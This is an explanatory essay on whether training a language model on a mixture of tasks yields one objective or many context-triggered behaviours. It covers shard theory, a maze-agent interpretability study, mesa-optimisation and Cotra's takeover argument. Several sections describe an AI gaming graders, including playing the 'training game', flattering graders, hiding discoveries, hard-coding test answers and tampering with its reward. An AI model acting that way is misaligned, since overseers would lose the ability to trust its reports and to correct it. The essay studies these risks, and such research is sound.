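# Does training on many tasks produce one objective or many context-specific policies?

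## What a training mixture asks of a network

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Developers now train a single model on very different kinds of tasks, including mathematics, conversation, programming and operating other software, and each kind has its own standard of success. The training mixture is the set of tasks and the share of each. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training on such a mixture produces a system that pursues one objective everywhere or a set of behaviours that different contexts trigger.

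The disagreement matters for shutdown because people can order a system to stop in any context, including ones that training never covered. A system with a single aim that stopping would frustrate has the same reason to resist in every context, whereas one with context-specific behaviours could comply in some and resist in others.

### How one network comes to do many tasks

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

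The two later stages use explicit mixtures. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares ways to train one model on several domains, used about 14 million fine-tuning examples, 31% of them chat, 28% code, 21% mathematics and 16% science. Lists of RL targets are longer. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA lists these targets for its model of the same name: terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, tool calling, mathematics, code, science, safety, chat, instruction following, questions about long documents, inductive and transductive reasoning, structured output and general usability.

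Each domain has its own grader. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A separate reward model scores chat answers, and an answer to a prompt with formatting instructions is scored by the fraction of those instructions it satisfies. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's training software for a later model sends each sample to the grader for its environment.

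The training software tracks which grader will score each prompt, but the network receives only its input. A context cue is any feature of that input that the network can use to distinguish one part of the mixture from another. Some cues are deliberate. During the RL stage in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA switched up to 2% of the prompts into a "low-effort" mode so that the model would learn to reason less when a user selects that mode. Other cues are accidents of data collection, such as a house style in the wording of exam questions.

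### The joint objective, prompt by prompt

A policy is a rule that gives, for every prompt x, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y. By this definition, which *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) sets out, a language model is a policy. Let Dₖ be the prompts of task k, Rₖ its reward and wₖ its share of the mixture. Training on the whole mixture then amounts to maximising

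J(π) = Σₖ wₖ · E[Rₖ(x, y)], with x drawn from Dₖ and y drawn from π(· | x).

Cai and colleagues write the same objective as an average over domains. Its main property appears once the sum runs over prompts instead of tasks. Let p(x) = Σₖ wₖDₖ(x) be the overall frequency of prompt x, and let p(k | x) = wₖDₖ(x) / p(x) be the probability that a prompt with exactly this text came from task k. Rearranging gives

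J(π) = Σₓ p(x) · E[R̄(x, y)], where R̄(x, y) = Σₖ p(k | x) · Rₖ(x, y).

The term for each prompt depends only on the policy's behaviour on that prompt, so a network with enough capacity to answer each prompt independently reaches the maximum by always giving the response with the highest R̄. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) states the equivalent result for one-step decision problems, that a sufficiently expressive policy can take the action with the highest mean reward in each context. For an agent that acts over many turns, y stands for the whole sequence of actions, and the argument still holds as long as the earlier turns remain in the network's input.

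If every prompt reveals its task, p(k | x) is 1 for one task and 0 for the rest. The optimum is then the best response to each prompt under that task's reward, whatever the shares wₖ. This optimum neither requires the responses to serve a common aim nor rules it out. Both a system whose objective is to score highly with whatever grader is present and a lookup table of the best responses would reach it.

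Take a mixture of two tasks, a quiz whose grader wants a bare number and a tutoring task whose grader wants an explanation. The prompt is "What is 15% of 80?", and the invented scores for three possible responses are these:

| Response | Quiz grader | Tutoring grader | Average if the odds are 50:50 | Average if quiz is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Full explanation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
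| One line of working, then "12" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose quiz prompts include the line "Answer with a number only" and tutoring prompts do not. The best policy answers a quiz prompt with "12" and a tutoring prompt with an explanation, for an average score of 1.0. This policy stays the best whether quiz prompts make up 5% or 95% of the mixture.

If the line is removed, the text is identical in both tasks. At even odds, the compromise then has the highest expected score, 0.7, although neither grader alone would rank it top. It remains the best answer while the probability of the quiz is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, the best answer is the one that the more likely task's grader ranks top. The best answer therefore depends on each task's share of the mixture. If both tasks produce this prompt equally often, moving the mixture from 50:50 to 80:20 changes the best answer from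 the compromise to "12". Losing the cue also lowers the best expected score by 0.3 points per prompt at even odds. Training on such a mixture therefore favours a network that picks up any feature, however incidental, that predicts which grader will score the answer.

### Where practice departs from the formula

Developers often penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the network before RL. The best policy then spreads its probability over several responses, in proportion to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the reference model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this, again working one prompt at a time. In the ambiguous quiz case, if β = 0.5 and the reference model assigns equal probability to all three responses, the compromise gets 43% of the probability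 and the other two just under 29% each.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that actual algorithms only approximate this target. The algorithm that Cai and colleagues use, for example, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A grader whose scores all lie within a tenth of a point can then influence training about as strongly as one that uses the full range. On ambiguous prompts, this shifts the balance between two tasks away from the plain weighted average.

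Learned graders introduce a different distortion. Many reward models are trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the raters' circumstances are hidden, the standard method combines their judgements by Borda count, which ranks each response by how often it beats the alternatives, regardless of the margin. If the quiz has a 60% share in the example above, and raters always choose the response their task scores higher, "12" wins 1.2 comparisons on average and the compromise wins 1.0. "12" therefore ranks first, even though the compromise has the higher expected reward (0.7 against 0.6).

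Safety training includes real prompts that are ambiguous in a similar way, except that the user's intent is unclear instead of the task. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's model o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered one in full and refused the other, whose wording sounded slightly more sinister. A policy that chooses between two responses at a threshold behaves this way, because a small change in the estimated odds of malice can flip the entire answer. To fix this, OpenAI trained models to give a middle response, with general guidance but no operational detail, and multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so that an unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT use, this made answers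 to dual-use requests safer and left safety on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones about the same. The parallel with the quiz is imperfect, since OpenAI's reward scores the middle response highly in its own right instead of averaging over two intents. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which holds a task fixed and varies the intent behind it, still found models that reversed their behaviour under minor paraphrases.

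The assumption of enough capacity is the weakest part of the argument. All prompts share the same weights, so an update for one changes the answers to others. Cai and colleagues found frequent gradient conflict, in which the updates that help two tasks point against each other. The decomposition describes where training would end if it succeeded completely, but it does not determine which of the many networks that score equally well training finds.

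### Three meanings of "unified"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "unified", which can refer to the weights, the method or the aim.

A network can have a single set of weights without having been trained as a single policy. NVIDIA used to train its models on different tasks in separate stages and, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), now trains on all of them at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training separate experts for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merging their weights. Nemotron 3.5 Super combines the two approaches. After joint RL, NVIDIA trained specialist teachers from the same checkpoint and distilled them into one student. The student writes a response, and the teacher for that domain rates it token by token. In the first round, 35% of prompts went to the agentic teacher, 25% to the reasoning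 teacher, 20% to the alignment teacher and 15% to a teacher for visual tools, with the rest going to a frozen copy of the student. The student is thus trained by design to reproduce several domain policies in a single network.

A network has one general method if it tackles different tasks in a similar way. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives an example. It trained five adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on one kind of task. One adapter was trained on questions about PDF documents, with no software tools to call. It gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench, a test of automated office work, where it read the spreadsheets more often than the original model did. The adapter trained on tool use learned to look before acting, and the share of tasks in which it never opened the inbox or the messaging app fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. Looking up the facts first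 is useful for almost any purpose, so a shared method is poor evidence of a shared purpose.

Here, a unified objective means a single goal that explains the system's choices in all contexts, including ones absent from training. The rival hypothesis is that the system learns a set of context-specific subpolicies, patterns of behaviour that appear only on inputs with certain cues.

### Why only new inputs can settle the matter

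On paper the two hypotheses collapse into each other. Let g(c | x) be the probability that prompt x activates subpolicy c. The whole bundle is then

π(y | x) = Σ_c g(c | x) · π_c(y | x),

which is itself one policy that reads the context. Anyone can also run the step backwards, by cutting the inputs of a single policy into regions and giving each region a name. Talk of goals does not escape the problem, because every behaviour maximises some utility function, for instance one that awards a point for doing exactly what the system does anyway. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that merely twitches. A description that fits any behaviour whatever cannot be what the two sides disagree about.

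The two accounts predict different behavior on inputs outside the training mixture. Suppose a pupil writes to the quiz-and-tutoring network, "My worksheet said 'Answer with a number only', and I don't see why the answer is 12." A policy that gives a bare number whenever that instruction appears would reply "12", while a policy that aims to give people what they need would explain percentages, even though both had perfect scores in training. One such result would not be conclusive, since a defender of the single aim can always propose a different aim afterward. The test is informative only if each side commits to its predictions beforehand and the predictions cover a range of new inputs.

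Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates "distinguishing" levels of a game, where the intended goal and a proxy call for different moves, from levels where they call for the same moves. For example, if the cheese in a maze is in the corner, an agent seeking the cheese and an agent seeking the corner both go to the same place, but they go to different places if the cheese is moved. Agents trained by every method in the study did well on levels where the two goals coincided, so only the distinguishing levels showed which agents had learned the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about labels. Even if every training label is correct, an agent may learn to predict either the truth or what the human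 engineer would say, and both policies are optimal on the training data.

The best policy in training can also be poor elsewhere. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. Peeking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo, but reading a hand-drawn map works every time in the training zoos, so standard RL selects map-reading. In a new zoo, a robot that misreads more than one map in twenty would do better to peek. They show that the remedy is to maximise return averaged over all the environments consistent with the training data. This is the same kind of average as R̄, with unknown worlds in place of unknown tasks. The joint objective includes no such average for unseen prompts, because p(x) is zero for them.

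A network's behaviour on those prompts therefore depends on other things, such as its architecture, its pretraining and the order of its training tasks. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training history. The study covers more than 100 training pipelines, with over 250 new environments for each.

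## The view that training yields many context-triggered behaviours

Shard theory is the most developed account of how past rewards could produce a set of behaviours, each tied to its own kind of situation. The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, at first to explain human values. They define a shard as a group of computations that similar rewards have strengthened and that influence decisions in situations like those where the rewards occurred.

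Their account assumes that most of the brain's local wiring starts out random, that the brain learns constantly by predicting what comes next, and that a crude inborn reward system strengthens whatever mental activity led to reward. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope argued that language models learn in much the same way, mostly through prediction, with a little RL afterwards to direct what they have learned.

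### From one sip of juice to a shard

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to like juice. Suppose her genes supply a simple circuit that produces reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to pick up a pouch of juice and sip. The reward triggers credit assignment, which strengthens the recent computations that led to the reward. One of these is roughly "if there is a pouch in the middle of my view, move my arm towards it", and it now fires more readily when a pouch is in view. At this stage the baby has only reflexes, so juice behind her back does not affect what she does.

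Meanwhile, the baby is learning through prediction to model the room, including things out of sight. One day she turns around while her model places a juice pouch behind her. She sees the pouch, and her existing reflex makes her grab it. Credit assignment now strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and links the turn to the belief that juice is behind her. She learns further steps in the same way. Eventually she can compare plans, and her juice computations make her more likely to choose a plan that she expects to end in juice. Pope and Turner call this influence "bidding", but they compare most shards to a thermostat or a bacterium rather than to small agents, and expect them to share a single model of the world.

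A shard should have the most influence in situations like those that built it. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few would send the price of the shoes to save a distant one. The rewards that built their concern for children came mostly face to face. The theory also explains why some shoppers avoid the sweets aisle. An agent with one fixed objective could walk down the aisle and buy nothing, but someone whose desire for sweets grows at the sight of them has a reason to stay away. It would count against the theory if, for example, tall sunflowers reliably made people timid, because no plausible history of rewards connects the two.

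For a neural network, a short calculation gives "similar situations" an exact meaning. In the simplest RL methods, after the network gives response y to prompt x, the change in its weights θ is

Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(y | x),

where η is the step size and A is the amount by which the reward beat a baseline, such as the average for other responses to the same prompt. For a small step, the effect on any response y′ to another prompt x′ is approximately

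Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A · ⟨∇ log π(y′ | x′), ∇ log π(y | x)⟩.

The inner product is large when the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way, and close to zero when they depend on different weights. A rewarded behaviour therefore spreads to other prompts to the extent that the network processes them like the rewarded one, which may not match how similar the prompts look to a person.

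### Why reward need not become the goal

Reward enters the weight update only as a multiplier that sets the size and direction of the change, and the network can learn from it without representing it. Turner builds on this to argue that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent tries to get. For example, a person might press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens those. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no established habit of seeking to press it. Its existing tendencies would also weigh against pressing the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and less rubbish would end up in the bin. Pope made a similar point about pretraining in the AXRP interview, saying that developers trained GPT-4 to minimise prediction error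 but that doing so is not GPT-4's goal.

Turner argues that training selects for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for agents that want reward. He is answering the objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore select agents that want it. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects does as well as one that cares about reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people want many other things.

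Training also cannot reinforce what an agent never tries. In the comments on Lawrence Chan's December 2022 summary and critique of shard theory, Turner imagined a bug that would give AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, a million points for an exact sequence of 300 actions. AlphaStar would almost certainly never stumble on the sequence, so training would not produce a reward maximiser even on the training levels. Turner thought there was about a 2–5% chance that agents would end up making decisions mainly on the basis of reward, or something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they would care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

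Turner has since revised part of the argument. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for RL to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before RL begins. By 2025 he accepted that RL could strengthen thoughts about reward, and he considered reward-seeking more likely than before, though he still did not expect ordinary RL to produce it on its own.

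Critics often cite reward hacking as evidence against Turner. He replies that a model that hard-codes the answers to software tests has found an unintended way to pass them, which does not show that it values the reward signal itself. He would count a system as a reward optimiser if it tried to influence the signal and, in varied contexts, chose extra reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time when it could not have both. In an Anthropic experiment he cites, an earlier Claude model almost never rewrote its own reward function, even after training meant to lead it step by step towards doing so. That experiment tested only for tampering. A model could also give ordinary, correct answers because they score well, and Turner concedes that researchers have no reliable test for that motive.

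### What the theory predicts for a mixture

In the earlier example, a network is trained on quizzes and tutoring, and the line "Answer with a number only" marks the quiz prompts. Working out 15% of 80 helps with both tasks, so training on either one strengthens that ability. Shard theory therefore predicts that the network will use the same arithmetic for both tasks and choose between two styles of answer based on a cue in the context.

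A message from a pupil who quotes the quiz instruction while asking why the answer is 12 contains cues for both styles. On the shard account, both tendencies become active, the one whose past training more closely matches the message usually determines the answer, and a small change in wording can reverse the result. Both tendencies should weaken gradually as prompts become less like either task. A network with the single aim of giving people what they need would give the same kind of answer whatever the wording.

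The same mechanism can also favour more unified computations that help across tasks. In a mixture of ten equally common tasks, a computation that helps with one task can be reinforced on a tenth of the prompts, while one that helps with all ten can be reinforced on every prompt. Turner noted in 2022 that a broad curriculum might therefore strengthen thoughts about reward, since they could help with both mazes and sonnets. LawrenceC considers this a good reason to expect advanced systems to behave as if they sought reward. With each new kind of task, fewer other features stay perfectly correlated with reward. For example, heading for red objects may work in every maze but doesn't help with writing a sonnet.

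Turner replies that training on a broad mixture of tasks selects as much for agents that simply do each rewarded activity as for agents with a single objective. His argument is plausible for the training tasks themselves. On mathematics prompts, a specialised computation can earn reward as often as a general one, so training does not necessarily remove it. Once every sampled answer to a prompt scores the same, the advantage A is zero and that prompt has no further effect on the weights. The disagreement matters most for prompts unlike any of the training tasks, where the specialised computations are only weakly active and a general one could determine the response.

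### A maze-solving network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner supervised, provides the best-known experimental support for shard theory. It studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained with RL on 100,000 generated mazes. The network receives an image of the maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays still. Reaching a piece of cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. During training the cheese was always within the 5×5 squares in the top-right corner, so an agent that sought the corner would have done nearly as well as one that sought the cheese.

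When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the corner block and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point. They used three distances to predict whether the network would reach the cheese: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the path distance from the split to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which is a little over a third fewer errors.

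Straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for path length. Path length already gives the number of steps to the cheese, so this extra influence suggests, as the researchers conclude, that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. Such distances tend to rise and fall together, so Peli Grietzer later tested four candidate influences more carefully. He found strong evidence for two and weak evidence for a third, and dismissed the fourth as a statistical artefact.

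The team also found that, at a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers, had high values at the cheese's position. They replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the parting point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the different maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels mostly convey where the cheese is but also carry other information. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to +5.5 often sent the network to the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the network more reliably than any of these edits, which suggests that other parts of the network, which the researchers did not find, also track the cheese.

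Two further edits bear more directly on the number of goals. The team recorded how the presence of cheese changed the layer's activity and subtracted that difference, which made moves towards the cheese much less likely across 100 mazes. They also recorded how the activity changed when the maze's reachable corner was higher up. Adding this "top-right" difference made the network more likely to head for the corner. Applying both edits together produced both effects. Adding the cheese difference or subtracting the corner difference had little effect. If a single mechanism set the balance between cheese and corner, adjusting it in either direction should have changed both tendencies. Partly separate mechanisms fit the results better, although a tendency already close to its maximum would also be hard to increase.

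Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context and represents at least the cheese goal redundantly. The experiment shows that one network can keep two tendencies that training never required it to separate, and that researchers can alter them by changing the network's internals. It is less informative about training on a mixture of tasks, because the network learned a single task with a single reward. The second goal arose because the cheese's position made that reward ambiguous, whereas mathematics and chat have different graders and usually different cues.

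A single objective could also explain the choices, since an agent that valued both the cheese and the corner, and discounted each by distance, would switch between them in much the same way. Some critics also say that the edited channels may represent only where the cheese is, not a motivation to reach it. Turner replies that any motivation must be made of parts that are not themselves motivations. That is reasonable, but it means that finding a channel that tracks the cheese is not the same as finding a shard. Critics also predicted that a modestly better training method would produce an agent that seeks only cheese, whereas Turner expected the mixed behaviour to survive many slight changes. The network never learned language, so the experiment cannot show how RL affects a model that already has concepts of tasks, graders and reward.

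### Restated heuristics and missing definitions

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects that shard theory is not really a theory. Many machine-learning researchers, particularly those sceptical of deep learning, already assume that a trained network is a set of heuristics, and he thinks shard theory mostly restates this. Pope and Turner insist that shards are not full agents. Ngo thinks they neglect the most interesting possibility, that heuristics might combine into subagents, and those into larger subagents, with each level pursuing goals more consistently than the one below. Marvin Minsky described the mind in similar terms in *Society of Mind*.

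Turner answers that people who speak of "a set of heuristics" usually mean a collection of shallow statistical rules. He means heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence, and he cares about the order in which they form. He agrees that the theory has a substantial gap between simple early shards and the reflective planning they are supposed to lead to. He had written about that transition, but he turned to experiments partly because he had not yet confirmed that real networks develop several situational shards at all, and the maze study gave him his first evidence that they do.

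His answer meets part of the objection. The claim that a history of rewards predicts when each behaviour will appear is more specific than "networks use heuristics", and it can be proved wrong. A more serious gap is that the theory offers no way to calculate whether a given bundle of shards will stay a bundle rather than become a single objective. Nate Soares and Thane Ruthenis, who have also replied to the theory, expect capable systems to end up with a single objective.

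LawrenceC raises a more basic problem: the theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one. Jacob Drori tries to supply both in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025). He would record the weight updates Δθ₁, Δθ₂ and so on during RL, then train a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each update as a sum of only a few of them:

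Δθₜ ≈ Σᵢ aₜᵢ · dᵢ, with most of the coefficients aₜᵢ equal to zero.

Each direction dᵢ would count as a shard, and the updates that use it would be the "similar" rewards that built it. Drori calls these choices somewhat arbitrary and had not run the method when he proposed it. Weight updates are far larger than the data sparse autoencoders usually handle, so they are difficult to store and the autoencoder might be too large to train. A few directions also might not be enough to reconstruct an update. He suggests using a subset of the weights and keeping only recent updates. He also cites a 2025 finding that RL changes relatively few of a language model's weights, which makes compact descriptions of the updates more plausible.

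His definition would make part of the theory testable in a model trained on a mixture of tasks. If mathematics updates and chat updates used mostly different directions, each task would have its own shards, while heavy overlap would suggest that the tasks share them. Researchers would also need to remove a direction and check that behaviour changes in the expected contexts and not in others, because a direction that describes how the weights changed might have little influence on what the finished network does. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* starts from the finished network instead, and uses the maze agent to work towards a mechanistic definition, with a focus on activation by context.

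### Which claims stand or fall together

LawrenceC divides shard theory into nine theses. The fifth holds that the more goal-directed shards will take control. The other eight are less tightly connected than they may appear:

| Thesis | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents consist of shards | The core claim |
| 2. Most shards concern things in the agent's model of the world | Could be true of an agent with a single goal |
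| 3. Shards influence a planner through learned "bids" | Needs thesis 1 and a planner |
| 4. Reward is a poor guide to what the agent aims at | Theses 1 and 2 support it, but it could be true without shards |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the order of experience and little on architecture | Two claims, and either could be true alone |
| 7. Developers can choose rewards that reliably produce the values they want | Needs a predictable link between training and values |
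| 8. Goal misgeneralisation need not be a separate problem | Needs thesis 7 |
| 9. The theory describes how people form values | Could be false of people and true of AI systems |

Only thesis 1 is essential to the idea that training on a mixture of tasks produces context-specific behaviours. Thesis 4 supports this idea less than participants in the debate sometimes imply, because an agent devoted entirely to cheese would not have reward as its goal but would still have a unified objective.

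Theses 6 and 7 are in some tension. If values depend on the order of experience, developers can shape them only if that dependence is regular enough to predict. LawrenceC doubts that it is, citing small networks trained to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). These networks solve the problem by representing numbers as waves. One-layer transformers settled on three to five main frequencies, while a simpler kind of network of similar size used up to 50, which suggests that what a network learns depends on its architecture. The transformers' frequencies also varied with their random starting weights, even though every run used the same full dataset at every step. These differences concern methods of addition rather than goals, but they show that it can be hard to predict from training data alone what a network will learn.

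Thesis 9 also has problems. LawrenceC mentions an argument by Geoffrey Miller that many human values are too heritable to fit the theory. Some animal behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Rats deprived of salt, for example, are drawn to signals of extremely salty water. These cases matter less for AI systems, which have no genes, than for Pope's approach to alignment. In the AXRP interview, he proposed that developers should copy the process by which people acquire values, because nobody can list everything that the process gets right. If developers relied on a mistaken account of that process, they would copy the wrong thing.

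## The view that training yields one objective

Researchers who expect a single objective to replace context-specific behaviours point to the variety of tasks in modern training. A network trained on ten kinds of problem can store a set of habits for each, but one trained on ten thousand may do better with something general. These researchers disagree about whether that would be a way of searching for good actions, a desire to score well, or a goal the system works out by examining its own habits.

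### One search procedure in place of many rules

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A network that learns to search in this way is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective is a mesa-objective, which may differ from the reward used to train it.

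Their argument starts from the premise that good performance requires a minimum amount of selection among possible policies. They measure selection in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of candidates. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning rules, or the network can do it at run time by searching for an action that suits the current case. Tuned rules have to cover every case that may come up, whereas a search only has to solve the current one.

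A simple formula expresses the trade-off. Suppose there are N situations and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total, and building a search that contributes x bits in each situation costs f(x) of them. The rest goes into tuning, which the N situations share out equally. The most selection per situation then comes from

x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ].

While the budget lasts, the best x is the point at which one more bit of search costs N bits of training. Hubinger and colleagues leave f open, but an invented example with P = 10,000 and f(x) = x² shows the effect:

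| Situations (N) | Bits from search, per situation | Bits from tuning, per situation | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

A further premise is that learning algorithms favour simple solutions. A program that can find a path through any maze can be shorter than the list of turns through one long maze. A preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a general path-finder even if training contained only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest where tasks differ in detail but share a high-level structure. It should disappear for a task such as classifying random noise, which has no structure to exploit.

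They also list forces that work against learning a search procedure. A penalty on running time favours rules prepared in advance. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that improves performance only once most of its parts are in place.

They call the formula a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. Suppose a tenth of the tuning helps in every situation, as arithmetic helps with both quizzes and tutoring. The quantity to maximise becomes (P − x²)(0.1 + 0.9/N) + x, and the best amount of search stays below 5 bits for any N. With 200 situations, search then supplies less than 1% of the total, compared with all of it under the original formula. Diverse tasks therefore favour search only to the extent that rules learned for old tasks don't help with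 new ones.

### What the search is for

If the argument succeeds, it establishes only a shared method. A search procedure needs a criterion, but the criterion can change from one search to the next. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the same strategy, a tree search guided by learned heuristics, works for chess, Go and shogi, even though Go, unlike the other two, is not won by checkmate. A network could likewise use one planner for mathematics, code and chat, and take a different objective for each from the prompt. The formula includes the amount of search but not its purpose. In a footnote, they say they assume that search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

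A defender could also apply the compression argument to the goals themselves. A network could save space by storing one rule that works out the right target for each task, instead of storing every target separately.

However, working out what to aim for at run time takes computation and can go wrong. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect training to build in proxies, goals that usually lead to reward and are easier to pursue directly. People, for example, care about food, community and mating for their own sake. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Training should favour proxies more strongly in complex environments, where they save more computation and there are more of them to choose from. Diverse training could therefore produce a network that uses one planner to pursue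 many goals.

Hubinger and colleagues expect that, with enough training on diverse tasks, a mesa-optimiser will learn exactly what its training rewards. That knowledge could become its goal, or its goal could come to refer to whatever its model of the reward specifies. The knowledge could also remain a fact about the world that the system uses to keep scoring well while pursuing a different goal. As with the cheese and the corner, good performance in training would not reveal which goal the system had.

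### Scoring well as the aim that fits every task

The case for reward as the single aim rests on mistakes in grading. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company called Magma that trains one model, Alex, on mathematics, games, software, factual questions and business advice. Rewards come from people's judgements and from automatic scores. She assumes that this makes Alex capable of doing scientific research and of making creative plans. Her argument then runs as follows:

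1. A model this capable will understand that it is a model in training, and will know how the people who grade it think.
2. Graders make systematic errors, so on some tasks a response that misleads them scores higher than an honest one.
3. Working out what will score highest earns reward on every task, including those where graders err. Honest obedience earns less on those tasks.
4. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns more reward.

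She concludes that Alex will learn to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the graders and disregarding their intentions whenever those conflict with a high score. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have scored higher by hiding the discovery.

Training on a wide range of tasks might seem to keep an agent from learning the wrong objective. In one experiment that Cotra discusses, an agent trained to collect a gem that was always yellow later went after yellow objects instead of gems. Gems of many colours would have made shape the more obvious common feature. By the same logic, if graders had many different biases, those biases might cancel out and leave honesty as the only strategy that always works.

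In the essay's appendices, she replies that varied graders would make Alex less certain who was scoring it, and so more honest in some cases, but Alex would still know that someone was. It could look for clues to a grader's politics, or use flattery, which works on nearly everyone. More diverse tasks could even make matters worse. Fixed rules that worked before may score nearly as well as anything else on a narrow mixture of tasks. But when many tasks are unlike anything Alex has seen, working out how to maximise reward in the present episode beats such rules, and its advantage grows with the share of unfamiliar tasks.

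"Do what this task asks" also covers every task, though, including new ones. It leads to the same responses as "score well" wherever the graders are right, so only grading errors can make their scores differ. Suppose graders make an exploitable error on 2% of prompts, worth half a point each time. "Score well" then earns an average of 0.01 points more per prompt. Cotra points out that honesty can at best tie with playing the training game, and only if the developers remove every situation in which Alex could see that deceit would score higher. She thinks the training game would still be more likely in a tie, but she does not defend that claim in the essay.

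A small advantage from pursuing reward on 2% of prompts need not change the policy on the other 98%. If graders make errors only on political questions, a model that flatters them on those questions and does what the task asks on all others gets as much reward as a model that always pursues reward. Shard theory predicts this kind of context-specific policy.

Compression could determine which of them the model learns. Storing a few regular grading errors as exceptions takes little capacity, but many irregular ones may require the model to represent the grader. The strength of the argument therefore depends more on the number and variety of grading mistakes than on the number of tasks. Tasks graded mostly against a correct answer key leave less to exploit than tasks graded mostly by people.

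Some researchers have told Cotra that honest or obedient strategies may be especially simple or natural, so that training would find them first and keep them. She thinks relying on this is risky, because deep learning would have to be powerful enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to replace good behaviour with behaviour that predictably scores higher.

She also describes evidence that would change her mind. For example, researchers might show that a model recognises red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. She would want many such successes in different domains, and expects them to be very hard to produce. This test is relevant to claims that training falls short of the highest reward, but not to the patched policy, which earns the same reward as the training game on the training tasks.

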